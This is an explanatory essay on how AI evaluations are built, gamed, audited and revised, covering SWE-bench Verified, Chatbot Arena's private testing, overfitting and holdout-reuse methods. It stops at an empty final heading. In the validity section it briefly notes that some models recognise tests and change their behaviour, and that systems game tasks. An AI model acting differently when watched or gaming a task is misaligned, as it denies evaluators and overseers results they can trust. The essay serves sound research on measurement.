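# How AI evaluation methods improve: feedback between evaluators, developers and regulators

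## What AI evaluations measure and who acts on the results

An AI evaluation is a structured assessment of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Developers, the companies and groups that train and release AI models, run evaluations while they build a model and again before they release it. Governments, buyers and investors read the results because most of them have little other information about the model.

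Consistent ways of making AI evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice that NIST, the US standards agency, issued in January 2026 with its first draft guidance on the subject. Tests also become less useful over time, as models reach the top scores, questions leak into training data, and reviewers find mistakes in the questions. Evaluations therefore need upkeep, and the people who maintain them need to hear from the people who use the results.

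### From a bug report to a published score

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of programming skill with 500 tasks, each based on a real problem in a public software project. One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The function kernS crashed when given the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because it used a variable before assigning it a value. The model under test gets the bug report and a copy of the project's code, and must edit the code to fix the bug.

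OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that repairs are scored with tests the model never sees. Some tests fail on the broken code and must pass after the repair; for this task, a single line checks that kernS now returns the right expression. Others already passed and must still pass, which catches a repair that breaks something else. A task counts as solved only if both sets pass, with no partial credit. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks, or 166 of the 500.

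UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, builds its evaluation software around three components: a dataset of samples, a solver that produces the answers and a scorer that grades them. The solver includes more than the model, because a language model only produces text and needs a harness, the software around it during a test, to edit files. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page documenting the research organisation's own runs of that benchmark, describes a harness with a prompt, a loop in which the model takes an action and sees the output, a command line, file-editing tools, a budget of two million tokens (fragments of words) with a larger allowance for rereading, and a sealed environment with no network. Epoch AI also deletes the later history of each project's code, because it contains the human fix and a model could look it up.

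These choices greatly affect the score. After Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026, the key models it reran scored significantly higher. OpenAI reported that on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with one early harness and 28.3% with a better one.

Elicitation is the effort that evaluators put into getting a model's best performance. The score understates what the model can do if they put in too little effort, and overstates it if they tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the reported score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests a three-way split as a starting point. Evaluators explore with two to five tasks, tune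 on 70–80% of the set, and leave the remaining 20–30% untouched until the final run. The guidance ranks failure to keep these groups of tasks separate among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

The last step is interpretation, where even a correct score can be misread. A reader who sees 33.2% may conclude that GPT-4o could deal with a third of the bug reports in a real project. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, checked that kind of reading with later models in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers (the people who decide what enters a project's code) from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the automated tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers'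 inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the same projects had actually merged. Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy, and others did not fix the problem. METR cautions that the models, unlike human contributors, had one attempt and no feedback, and that better prompting might close much of the gap.

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. Evaluators distinguish construct validity (whether the test measures the ability it claims to measure) from external validity (whether the results hold outside the test). They are currently rather pessimistic about external validity. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* in September 2026 that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the settings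 tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a single model to a larger system, and then to several agents working together, adds more sources of variation. Some models also recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, which makes a good result harder to trust.

None of them concluded that the results are worthless. Mallen thought there was pretty strong evidence that when current systems game a task, they don't do it to pursue a long-term goal beyond that task. Evaluations can support this narrow claim far better than the broader claim that a model is safe.

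### Capabilities, behaviour, safeguards and safety arguments

SWE-bench Verified tests a capability. Tests of behaviour measure what a system tends to do, such as whether it lies or takes actions that nobody assigned to it. In tests of safeguards, evaluators try to get around a developer's protections against misuse, such as a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack.

Evaluators set up a test differently depending on what it measures. To find out whether a model could help build a weapon, they may need a version without safeguards, because a refusal hides the model's ability. They need the safeguards on when testing the safeguards themselves. A behaviour test measures how the system ordinarily acts in conditions close to real use, so the best performance an evaluator can get from it is often irrelevant.

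A reviewer of a developer's safety argument examines the reasoning that leads from test results to a decision. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual reasoning. The developer lists the ways in which a system could cause serious harm. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for the harmful ones, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer holds back the release or stops training until it has dealt with the risk. If the model fails, the developer infers that the model probably lacks the dangerous capability.

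That last inference holds only if the list of threats is complete, no system could do the harmful thing without also being able to do the proxy task, and the evaluators tried hard enough. Barnett and Thiergart thought that developers might justify these assumptions for human misuse, given enough expertise and access. They saw no clear way to justify them for AI systems acting on their own, since such a system might find a route to harm that no person had considered. The case for a model's safety can therefore remain weak even when the model fails every proxy task. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* calls reviews of this kind of reasoning methodology reviews, and treats them as separate from independent evaluations and from probing by subject experts.

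### Who can see what

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps the parties who produce evaluation results and act on them, as the basis for a computer simulation of how they influence one another. Developers have more information than the other parties. They see how people use their products, their internal test results, what sells and all public information, and they adjust training in response to benchmark results.

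Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its systems or review its safety claims. They include nonprofits, academic groups, companies and government institutes. They know their own tests thoroughly, but the developer decides how much they can see of an unreleased model. They often share one access point with other testers under a usage cap, and in some cases they have days to do their work where they once had weeks, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, should see more. Evaluators are also at a disadvantage when they use somebody else's test. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that reading a result accurately can take extensive knowledge of how the test was developed, which blurs the line between developing, conducting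 and interpreting an evaluation.

Users, whether individuals or large firms, cannot measure a model's capabilities directly, so they rely on leaderboards, news coverage and their own experience. That experience is valuable because users learn whether a system does the work they need, but benchmark developers may never hear what they learn.

Regulators rely on public scores, technical reports, audits, incident reports and the press. Dave and colleagues stress that regulators do not observe a developer's true capabilities or users' satisfaction, though they can order tests and compel disclosure. Most government AI institutes are scientific offices without those powers. A guest on Lawfare, a legal-affairs outlet, counted ten institutes, of which only the EU's AI Office was also a regulator.

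Funders watch scores, adoption, press coverage and incidents. Because developers with high scores attract more funding, a high score is worth more to them than the information it contains. The media decide which scores and failures everyone else hears about.

### A test is built, used, found wanting and revised

The history of SWE-bench shows how these parties make a test less useful over time and then fix it. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues built the original benchmark from solved problems in 12 Python projects. Teams competed on its leaderboard, and by August 2024 the best systems solved 20% of the tasks. OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark to judge how far its models could work on their own, so it examined the tasks and found that some were nearly impossible. In one, the bug report described a function that ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the function to issue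 a warning with exact wording, which the project's programmers had chosen in a discussion that the model could not read.

OpenAI then worked with 93 programmers to screen 1,699 tasks. Three people reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any of them removed it. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, which OpenAI admits was probably overzealous, and 500 of the remaining tasks became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks, though an easier mix of tasks could account for part of the overall rise.

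The repaired test also became less useful as it reached saturation, the point at which the best systems score so high that a test no longer separates them. Eighteen months after the repair, the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, and OpenAI asked in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the dataset. Saturation can set in well below 100% if a test rejects some correct answers, and OpenAI found that this one did.

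It also found contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may reproduce a memorised solution to a problem it could not otherwise solve. OpenAI had warned of this in 2024 because the tasks came from public code that developers routinely collect for training. The usual protection is to keep the questions secret. NIST has since started a programme that tests models on previously unseen data, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported in July 2026.

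OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the pass rate of leading models on the benchmark's public portion rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI began to investigate that benchmark too.

### Improving the model and improving the test

The same GPT-4o model rose from 16% to 33.2% because the test had changed, while the record rose from 74.9% to 80.9% because different models took the same test.

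The second increase is part of a loop where developers use results to improve the model. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described it to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a developer decides on a release. In the other loop, results expose a weakness in the test and someone fixes it. Developers can keep improving models even when nobody is fixing the tests, though people tend to call both processes "learning from evaluations".

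One reason is that a developer has everything it needs to run the first loop: the model, the record of its failures, the staff to fix them and a commercial reward for the higher score. Nobody has everything needed to improve the test. The evaluators who wrote it may not know what the models trained on, and users who find that a high-scoring system disappoints in practice have no particular reason to tell them. Dave and colleagues complain that methods for designing benchmarks still treat them as one-shot instruments that are finished at publication.

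A score can keep rising after a test has stopped being reliable. The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR provide a rare outside check. They judged that the models improved more slowly than the automated scores suggested, by about 9.6 percentage points a year. METR rightly treats this as weak evidence, because the difference shrinks and loses statistical significance when only the best models of their day are counted. There is much stronger evidence of a gap between the automated scores and the maintainers' judgements at a given time, but finding it required four people to read hundreds of patches.

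Fixing a flawed test also has drawbacks. After its upgrade in February 2026, Epoch AI had to rerun key models, and its default chart now omits earlier results. Anyone who wants to track progress over several years therefore has some reason to prefer a flawed test that doesn't change.

Incentives probably also affect which faults get repaired. The faults that OpenAI removed in 2024 had made models look weaker than they were. OpenAI justified the work on safety grounds, saying that a developer should not underestimate a risky capability, but the repair also doubled its own model's score. A developer gets no such benefit from repairing a fault that inflates scores. OpenAI did report contamination, which inflates scores, but by then the benchmark provided little further information about OpenAI's best models.

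## How training toward a test changes what its score means

A developer can raise its score without seeing the test questions if it can submit repeatedly and see the results. Suppose it changes a model slightly, submits it and scores a point higher. The change may have made the model better at the task, or it may only have happened to suit these questions. The developer can't tell which, so it keeps the change, makes another and submits again. After many rounds, the model contains some changes that help only on these questions, and it scores higher on them than it would on new questions of the same kind. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it can happen even when a developer acts in good faith.

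A developer that knows what sort of questions a test contains can also train on similar ones. The model then improves on questions of that sort, and would also score higher on a new set of them. But people usually take the score to measure something broader, such as programming skill or usefulness to the public, which may not have improved at all. Most of the remedies researchers have proposed deal only with overfitting.

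### Publishing the best of several attempts

The simplest kind of overfitting requires no learning, only selecting the highest of several scores. Suppose a developer trains N variants of a model, all with the same true score, and tests each of them once. Assume the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard error s. If the developer publishes only the highest result, it overstates the true score by c × s on average, where c is the expected value of the largest of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value of c is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, so most of the inflation comes from the first few variants.

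On a test with 500 questions, where each variant has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard deviation of a variant's score, s, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. Publishing the best of ten variants then adds 2.8 points to the score on average, and publishing the best of 27 adds 3.6. For comparison, the record on SWE-bench Verified, which also has 500 questions, rose by six points in six months.

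The size of the inflation depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the errors in their scores on a fixed test are correlated, and choosing the highest score inflates it less. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. If the variants also differ in ability, the highest scorer is probably a better model as well as a luckier one. Part of its lead would then be real, though its published score would still be too high on average.

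### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that assigns each competitor a strength π and assumes that i beats j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). Different visitors judge each model variant, so the errors in the variants' scores should be close to independent.

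In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested several unreleased variants at once under anonymous names, and that the leaderboard then showed a score only for the version they released. By their count, Meta tested 27 private variants between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten. Meta tested another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Academic labs tested none. In the abstract of the NeurIPS conference version, the researchers kept the count of 27 but attributed it only to "one provider".

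The researchers could not see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. They ran an experiment with models from Cohere, the AI company where many of them work. They entered the same small model twice without telling the operator that the two entries were identical. The entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

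The leaderboard's operator, Arena, correctly replied that the confidence intervals of the identical entries overlapped and that the difference was statistical noise. The intervals were about ±21 points. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11, and the scores of two identical entries will differ by 12 points on average. But the reply doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that publishes only its best result benefits from noise. With that standard error, the best of 27 equally able variants would score about 22 points too high.

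Arena estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the arithmetic above, that corresponds to a standard error of about five points, which is plausible because the error shrinks as votes accumulate. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but they report the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the 100-point figure depends on a spread between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily. The objection is reasonable, because a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and even a gain of 50 from 20 variants requires 27. Cohere's two larger variants differed by 38 points, so the lower figure isn't absurd, but one pair of models is little evidence.

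Arena argues more convincingly that the inflation fades after release, because visitors keep voting and the new votes played no part in the choice of variant. If the pre-release votes still count, a model that arrives with 3,000 votes and collects 2,000 more keeps roughly three-fifths of the inflation, since the old votes make up three-fifths of the total. Discarding the old votes would remove the inflation at once. Arena has promised that when more than ten variants were in testing at the same time, it will mark a model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh votes.

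Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to about three variants at a time. Readers who knew how many variants a developer had tried could discount its best score accordingly. Arena had first defended its policy by pointing out that it publishes only the score of the model the developer releases. Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that this skips the most interesting point, which is that a developer can look at the scores of dozens of models before deciding which one to release. Arena also denied favouritism, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, which it promised to state explicitly. Equal access would make the ranking fairer between developers without making the scores more accurate.

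Private testing also gives a developer data, because the developer receives the prompts that visitors send to models it hosts itself. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) together received less than 30%. Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

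To see how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, with Chatbot Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of each copy's training examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the leaderboard, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The copies' win rate against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9% as the share of Arena data increased. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order.

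Arena objected that ArenaHard involves no human votes and so cannot show what would happen on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its results have a 98.6% correlation with the leaderboard's rankings. But that correlation comes from comparing different models, so a model trained on these prompts might not gain as much with human voters. The contrast with MMLU is more informative, because the extra data more than doubled the win rate on the leaderboard's kind of prompt but did not improve general knowledge. Training on the questions that people ask may still be a sensible way to build a chatbot, depending on whether the site's visitors resemble the eventual users. Singh and colleagues doubt that they do, and point to a collection of 33,000 prompts from the site that contains dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

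### Limiting what each score reveals

Developers learn a little about the hidden answers from every published score, and this information adds up. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a test has n yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits k sets of random answers and looks at the scores. About half of the sets score above 50% by luck. The attacker discards the others and, on each question, gives the answer that most of the remaining sets gave. Each remaining set is slightly better than chance on these questions, so the majority is better still, and its score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n). With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the attacker would score about 61% on this test but still only about 50% on new questions.

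Blum and Hardt had in mind Kaggle, a platform that hosts prediction competitions. Kaggle restricts how often teams can submit and keeps a separate part of the test data for the final ranking. Its public leaderboard remains open to the attack because it reports each score to five decimal places. Their alternative, the Ladder, gives a team a new score only when the team has clearly beaten its own record. It works with error rates, so lower is better, and it needs a margin η (eta) that the organiser chooses in advance:

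1. Set the team's best error rate to infinity.
2. When a submission arrives, compute its error rate on the hidden answers.
3. If this is lower than the team's published best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Under this rule, the attacker learns almost nothing from most random submissions. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the published best can improve only about 1/η times, however many submissions the team makes. All the feedback the team receives would fit into a short message, which cannot contain much information about thousands of hidden answers.

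Blum and Hardt use this argument to prove that, for a suitable η, the published best will, with high probability, be within a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true error rate of the team's best submission. Under Kaggle's method, the gap can grow as √(k/n). If a team goes from 100 submissions to 10,000 on a test with 4,000 questions, √(k/n) becomes ten times as large, while the Ladder's bound rises by about 11%. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee a gap below a constant times √(log(k)/n). This limit is smaller than the Ladder's bound, so a better method may be possible.

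The margin η is hard to choose before a competition starts, so a second version of the Ladder sets it automatically. This version compares each new submission with the previous best question by question, and requires an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference. Its rankings of 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality were almost the same as Kaggle's. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the trial shows only that the Ladder does little harm to honest teams. The evidence that it stops dishonest teams comes from the proof and a simulated attack.

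The guarantee also assumes that each team has one account. A participant with several accounts receives separate feedback on each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that keeping the error within ε against a participant with M accounts takes on the order of M/ε³ questions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so ten accounts would require ten times as many questions as one. A developer with 27 variants under 27 names is in a similar position to a participant with 27 accounts.

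*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) addresses a more general problem, in which a researcher wants to check a long series of ideas against the same hidden data. The researcher can see a training set but can use the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares how each idea performs on the two sets. If the results agree to within a threshold such as 0.01, give or take some random noise, the algorithm returns the training result, which the researcher already had. If they disagree, it returns the holdout result with noise added. It stops answering after a fixed number of disagreements.

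The researcher thus learns something new about the holdout set only after overfitting to the training set. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of checks can grow exponentially with n, the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of failed checks allowed grows more slowly than n².

They illustrate the danger with pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no rule could be expected to predict the label more than half the time on new data. They then picked attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a prediction rule. The rule's measured accuracy was over 63% on an ordinary holdout set, but stayed close to the true 50% with Thresholdout. When the researchers included 20 attributes that carried some information about the label, they could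 still find a good rule using Thresholdout. Their settings were looser than the proof requires, so the experiment supports the method in practice but doesn't test the guarantee.

Both methods ensure that a score matches what the model would get on new questions from the same source. They do nothing about developers training on similar questions, and they fail if the answers have leaked some other way. They also deprive honest developers of useful information, because an unchanged score doesn't help them find out what went wrong.

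Blum and Hardt give a reason to worry less about reusing a test. Developers who use the score only to check whether their latest model is well above the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule, but those who try dozens of variants and pick the highest-scoring one are not.

### Writing new questions

Testing on new questions removes the inflation that earlier feedback can add to a score. If a developer picks the best of 27 variants on one set of questions and an evaluator then tests that variant on a second, unused set, the expected inflation in the second score is zero. However, the evaluator has to pay for the second set and make it comparable with the first.

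Chatbot Arena scores are hard to compare over time because visitors write the prompts, so the mixture constantly changes. The share of prompts in languages other than English, for example, rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The score of a model that left the leaderboard early reflects the old mixture. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped receiving votes, mostly without any announcement. They also simulated four models competing while the mixture of tasks changed, and found that retiring one model halfway through, without changing anything else, produced a different ranking of all four.

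A more ambitious idea is the dynamic benchmark, where people write questions that the latest model gets wrong, developers train on these questions, and the cycle repeats. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) examines how long this can keep producing better models. In its theory, human annotators find the cases that each model gets wrong, and the organiser adds them to the data used to train the next one. After the last round, all the models vote on each answer.

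If training were perfect, three rounds would be enough. Each model would correctly answer every question in its training data, including those its predecessors got wrong, so at most one of the three models could be wrong on any question and the majority would always be right.

Real training leaves some error rate, ε. Shirali and colleagues prove that three rounds then reduce the error of the majority vote to the order of ε², if the initial data resemble the cases of interest. For an ε of 5%, ε² is 0.25%. More rounds don't guarantee further progress. For any number of rounds from three up, they construct a case in which the error of the majority vote remains at least ε²/8. This can happen because, as each round's mistakes are added to the data, those from earlier rounds make up a smaller share of it. Eventually a model can fail on all of the old cases again without its overall error exceeding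 ε.

No model can learn labels that annotators assigned at random, so models keep getting these cases wrong and the organiser keeps adding them to the benchmark. If their share of the original data is larger than ε, they come to fill a substantial part of the benchmark, and models trained on it get worse at ordinary cases. Someone therefore needs to find and remove the faulty questions in a benchmark that selects for difficulty.

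The researchers also describe how to reduce the error further by running the three-round process three times and feeding the mistakes of each combined model into the next run. This guarantees an error of the order of ε³, but it takes nine rounds of annotation, and they know of no dynamic benchmark that has had more than 20 rounds.

The theorem shows that progress can stall after three rounds, but not how often it does. To find out, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and 50 times on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. In both cases the error levelled off above zero, although an error of zero was attainable. The simulations used small models, and existing data instead of human question-writers. The theory also assumes that ε stays fixed. A developer that trains a larger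 model between rounds may well lower ε, and the proof does not rule out that kind of progress.

The result also concerns how much models improve when developers train on the new questions, and questions that are no longer useful for training can still be useful for measurement. But if people chose the questions because the last model failed on them, a score on them is a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary requests.

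### Keeping the questions secret

Held-out questions partly guard against contamination, because a developer cannot train on questions it has never seen. But repeated scores still leak information, as Blum and Hardt's attack shows, and a developer that hosts its own model receives the questions during the test. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions, and a secret test may measure something slightly different from what its public description suggests.

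Dave and colleagues simulate the evaluation ecosystem to explore this last problem. Six simulated developers compete for 40 rounds, with 13 benchmarks in use by the end. Each developer has six numbers representing its ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (carrying out tasks with little supervision). A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these numbers plus noise. The published score is the developer's best so far, so it never falls. User satisfaction depends on the same abilities, but the weights reflect what users need. For each benchmark, the researchers measure the gap between the score and the satisfaction of the users whose needs most resemble what that benchmark tests.

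They ran one version in which language models made the strategic decisions for developers, funders and the regulator, and another with fixed rules. With language models, replacing public questions with private ones narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs. With fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks and widened on the same three, as well as slightly on Adversarial Robustness.

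Keeping a benchmark secret can backfire, as Clinical Reasoning shows. Despite its name, this benchmark mainly rewards knowledge, which has a weight of 0.65. Across all 13 benchmarks, reasoning has more weight (about 0.26) than knowledge (about 0.16), so the developers have concentrated on reasoning and are better at it. The private version of Clinical Reasoning moves some weight from knowledge to reasoning. For a hypothetical developer with 0.7 for reasoning and 0.5 for knowledge, moving a tenth of the total weight raises the score by 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 0.02. The model is the same and its users are no more satisfied, so a score that was already too high rises further.

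This result depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions. They chose each benchmark's weights and the direction in which the private versions' weights differ, and they estimated users' needs from evidence on how different professions use AI. Most importantly, they modeled secrecy mainly as a change in weights. When they kept the weights the same and only made the questions private, the pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in between 40% and 70% of runs. The set of benchmarks whose gaps widen also depends on the setup. Clinical and Legal Reasoning never showed a wider gap under fixed rules if the opening set of benchmarks included one on specialist expertise, and four of the 13 benchmarks change direction if only safety-minded users are counted.

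In one check, under fixed rules, between 93% and 96% of the change in the gap came from marking the same abilities with different weights. On 11 of the 13 benchmarks, secrecy had no detectable effect on the abilities that developers built. The simulation is therefore weak evidence on whether secret questions stop developers from training toward a test, which is the main reason for having them. It better supports the narrower claim that a secret test with a different mixture of questions from the public one can mislead people even if nobody cheats.

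Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses and did not test whether any real benchmark has this flaw. An evaluator can guard against it by writing all the questions first and then randomly choosing which ones to keep secret. The public and secret questions will then measure the same thing, so if a model does much better on the public ones, the most likely explanation is contamination.

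## How errors in a test are found and corrected

A score can be wrong even if no developer has trained toward the test. A model can lose points for correct answers if the answer key has mistakes, or gain points for unfinished work if the grader checks too little. A full correction has five steps: someone flags suspicious questions, experts review them, the benchmark's owner repairs or removes the bad ones, evaluators rerun older models on the corrected version, and the owner publishes the change.

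Most benchmarks rarely go through these steps after release, largely because expert review is expensive. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and few organisations could pay specialists to reread them all. Someone therefore has to choose which questions the experts should review.

### Flagging questions from the pattern of answers

A teacher can often spot a bad exam question from students' results alone. If the best students tend to get it wrong and the weakest tend to get it right, the answer key probably has a mistake. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI, with language models in place of students.

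The simplest version is the item-total correlation, which is the correlation between success on one question and the total score. For a question that is either right or wrong, it equals

r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p))

where M₁ is the average total score of the models that got the question right, M₀ is the average for those that got it wrong, s is the standard deviation of all the total scores, and p is the share of models that got it right. Suppose half the models answer a question correctly and average 60% on the whole test, while the other half average 70%, and s is 15 points. Then r is (−10/15) × 0.5, or about −0.33, and an expert should look at the question.

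A negative value is suspicious because of an assumption that people make whenever they summarise a model by its total score. Truong and colleagues prove that if the total contains all the information the test provides about a model's ability, the chance of a right answer must follow the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Greater ability raises that chance on every question, so models that do well on one question should tend to do well on the others, and every item-total correlation should be positive.

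For their main trial, the researchers used a related statistic, the tetrachoric correlation, which compares questions in pairs. It assumes that each right-or-wrong result reflects a hidden continuous quantity, and it estimates how strongly the two questions' hidden quantities are correlated. The researchers averaged each question's correlations with all the others, flagged the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, and gave them to reviewers who included two licensed medical professionals and a native Thai speaker. The highest share of flagged questions that the reviewers confirmed as faulty in any benchmark was 84%, or 42 of 50. This figure applies to the tetrachoric correlation, not the item-total correlation.

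The precision also needs to be compared with that of a random sample. In GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, so 50 random questions would contain four or five of them. But when Truong and colleagues inspected the first 100 questions and also counted grading errors, they found about 30 invalid ones. By that standard, 50 random questions would contain about 15. Only one or two of the 30 were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key, and the rest were grading errors. For example, the answer to one question is seven dollars, and the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although prices in the question have two decimal places.

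The flags miss some faults. If every model fails a question, the results don't vary and the correlation is undefined, so an impossible question can go unflagged. The flags also pick out some sound questions, because a question that draws on a different skill from the rest of the test can have a negative correlation. Language models are also less varied than students, since many have similar training data and make the same mistakes. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Even then, their three statistics picked out different sets of bad questions in GSM8K, and none found them all.

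### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI used a rough filter to look for faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks it had screened in 2024. It ran its model o3 on every task 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in at least 59.4% (about 82) of the 138 tasks.

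In 49 of these tasks, the hidden tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One task was to improve how a tool that draws diagrams of code handles type hints. The tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for work that was not in the description. A task from SymPy described one bug in a function for finding roots, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs, and models often fixed only the described bug and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other faults.

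The 82 faulty tasks mean that at least 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty. The 59.4% rate is not a fair estimate for the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI picked the 138 for being hard to pass, and a test that rejects correct repairs is hard to pass. The tasks that o3 solved consistently should contain far fewer faults of this kind. If 59.4% of all 500 tasks had been practically impossible, scores could hardly have exceeded 41%, but the record was 80.9%. With 82 impossible tasks, the limit would be 83.6%, which is consistent with that record.

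However, many of those 362 tasks could have the opposite fault, a test that accepts a bad repair. Such a test helps models pass, so an audit that begins with failures won't find it. That kind of audit also misses memorised answers, which OpenAI had to investigate separately. It noticed that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

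OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, using up to 15 turns to draw out memorised text. GPT-5 had been given the answers, so a second model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. This is strong evidence that the models had been trained on some of the tasks, but weaker evidence for OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. OpenAI did not estimate how many points the memorised tasks were worth. The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved would account for at most 6.2 points.

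### How SWE-bench Pro scores could exceed 70%

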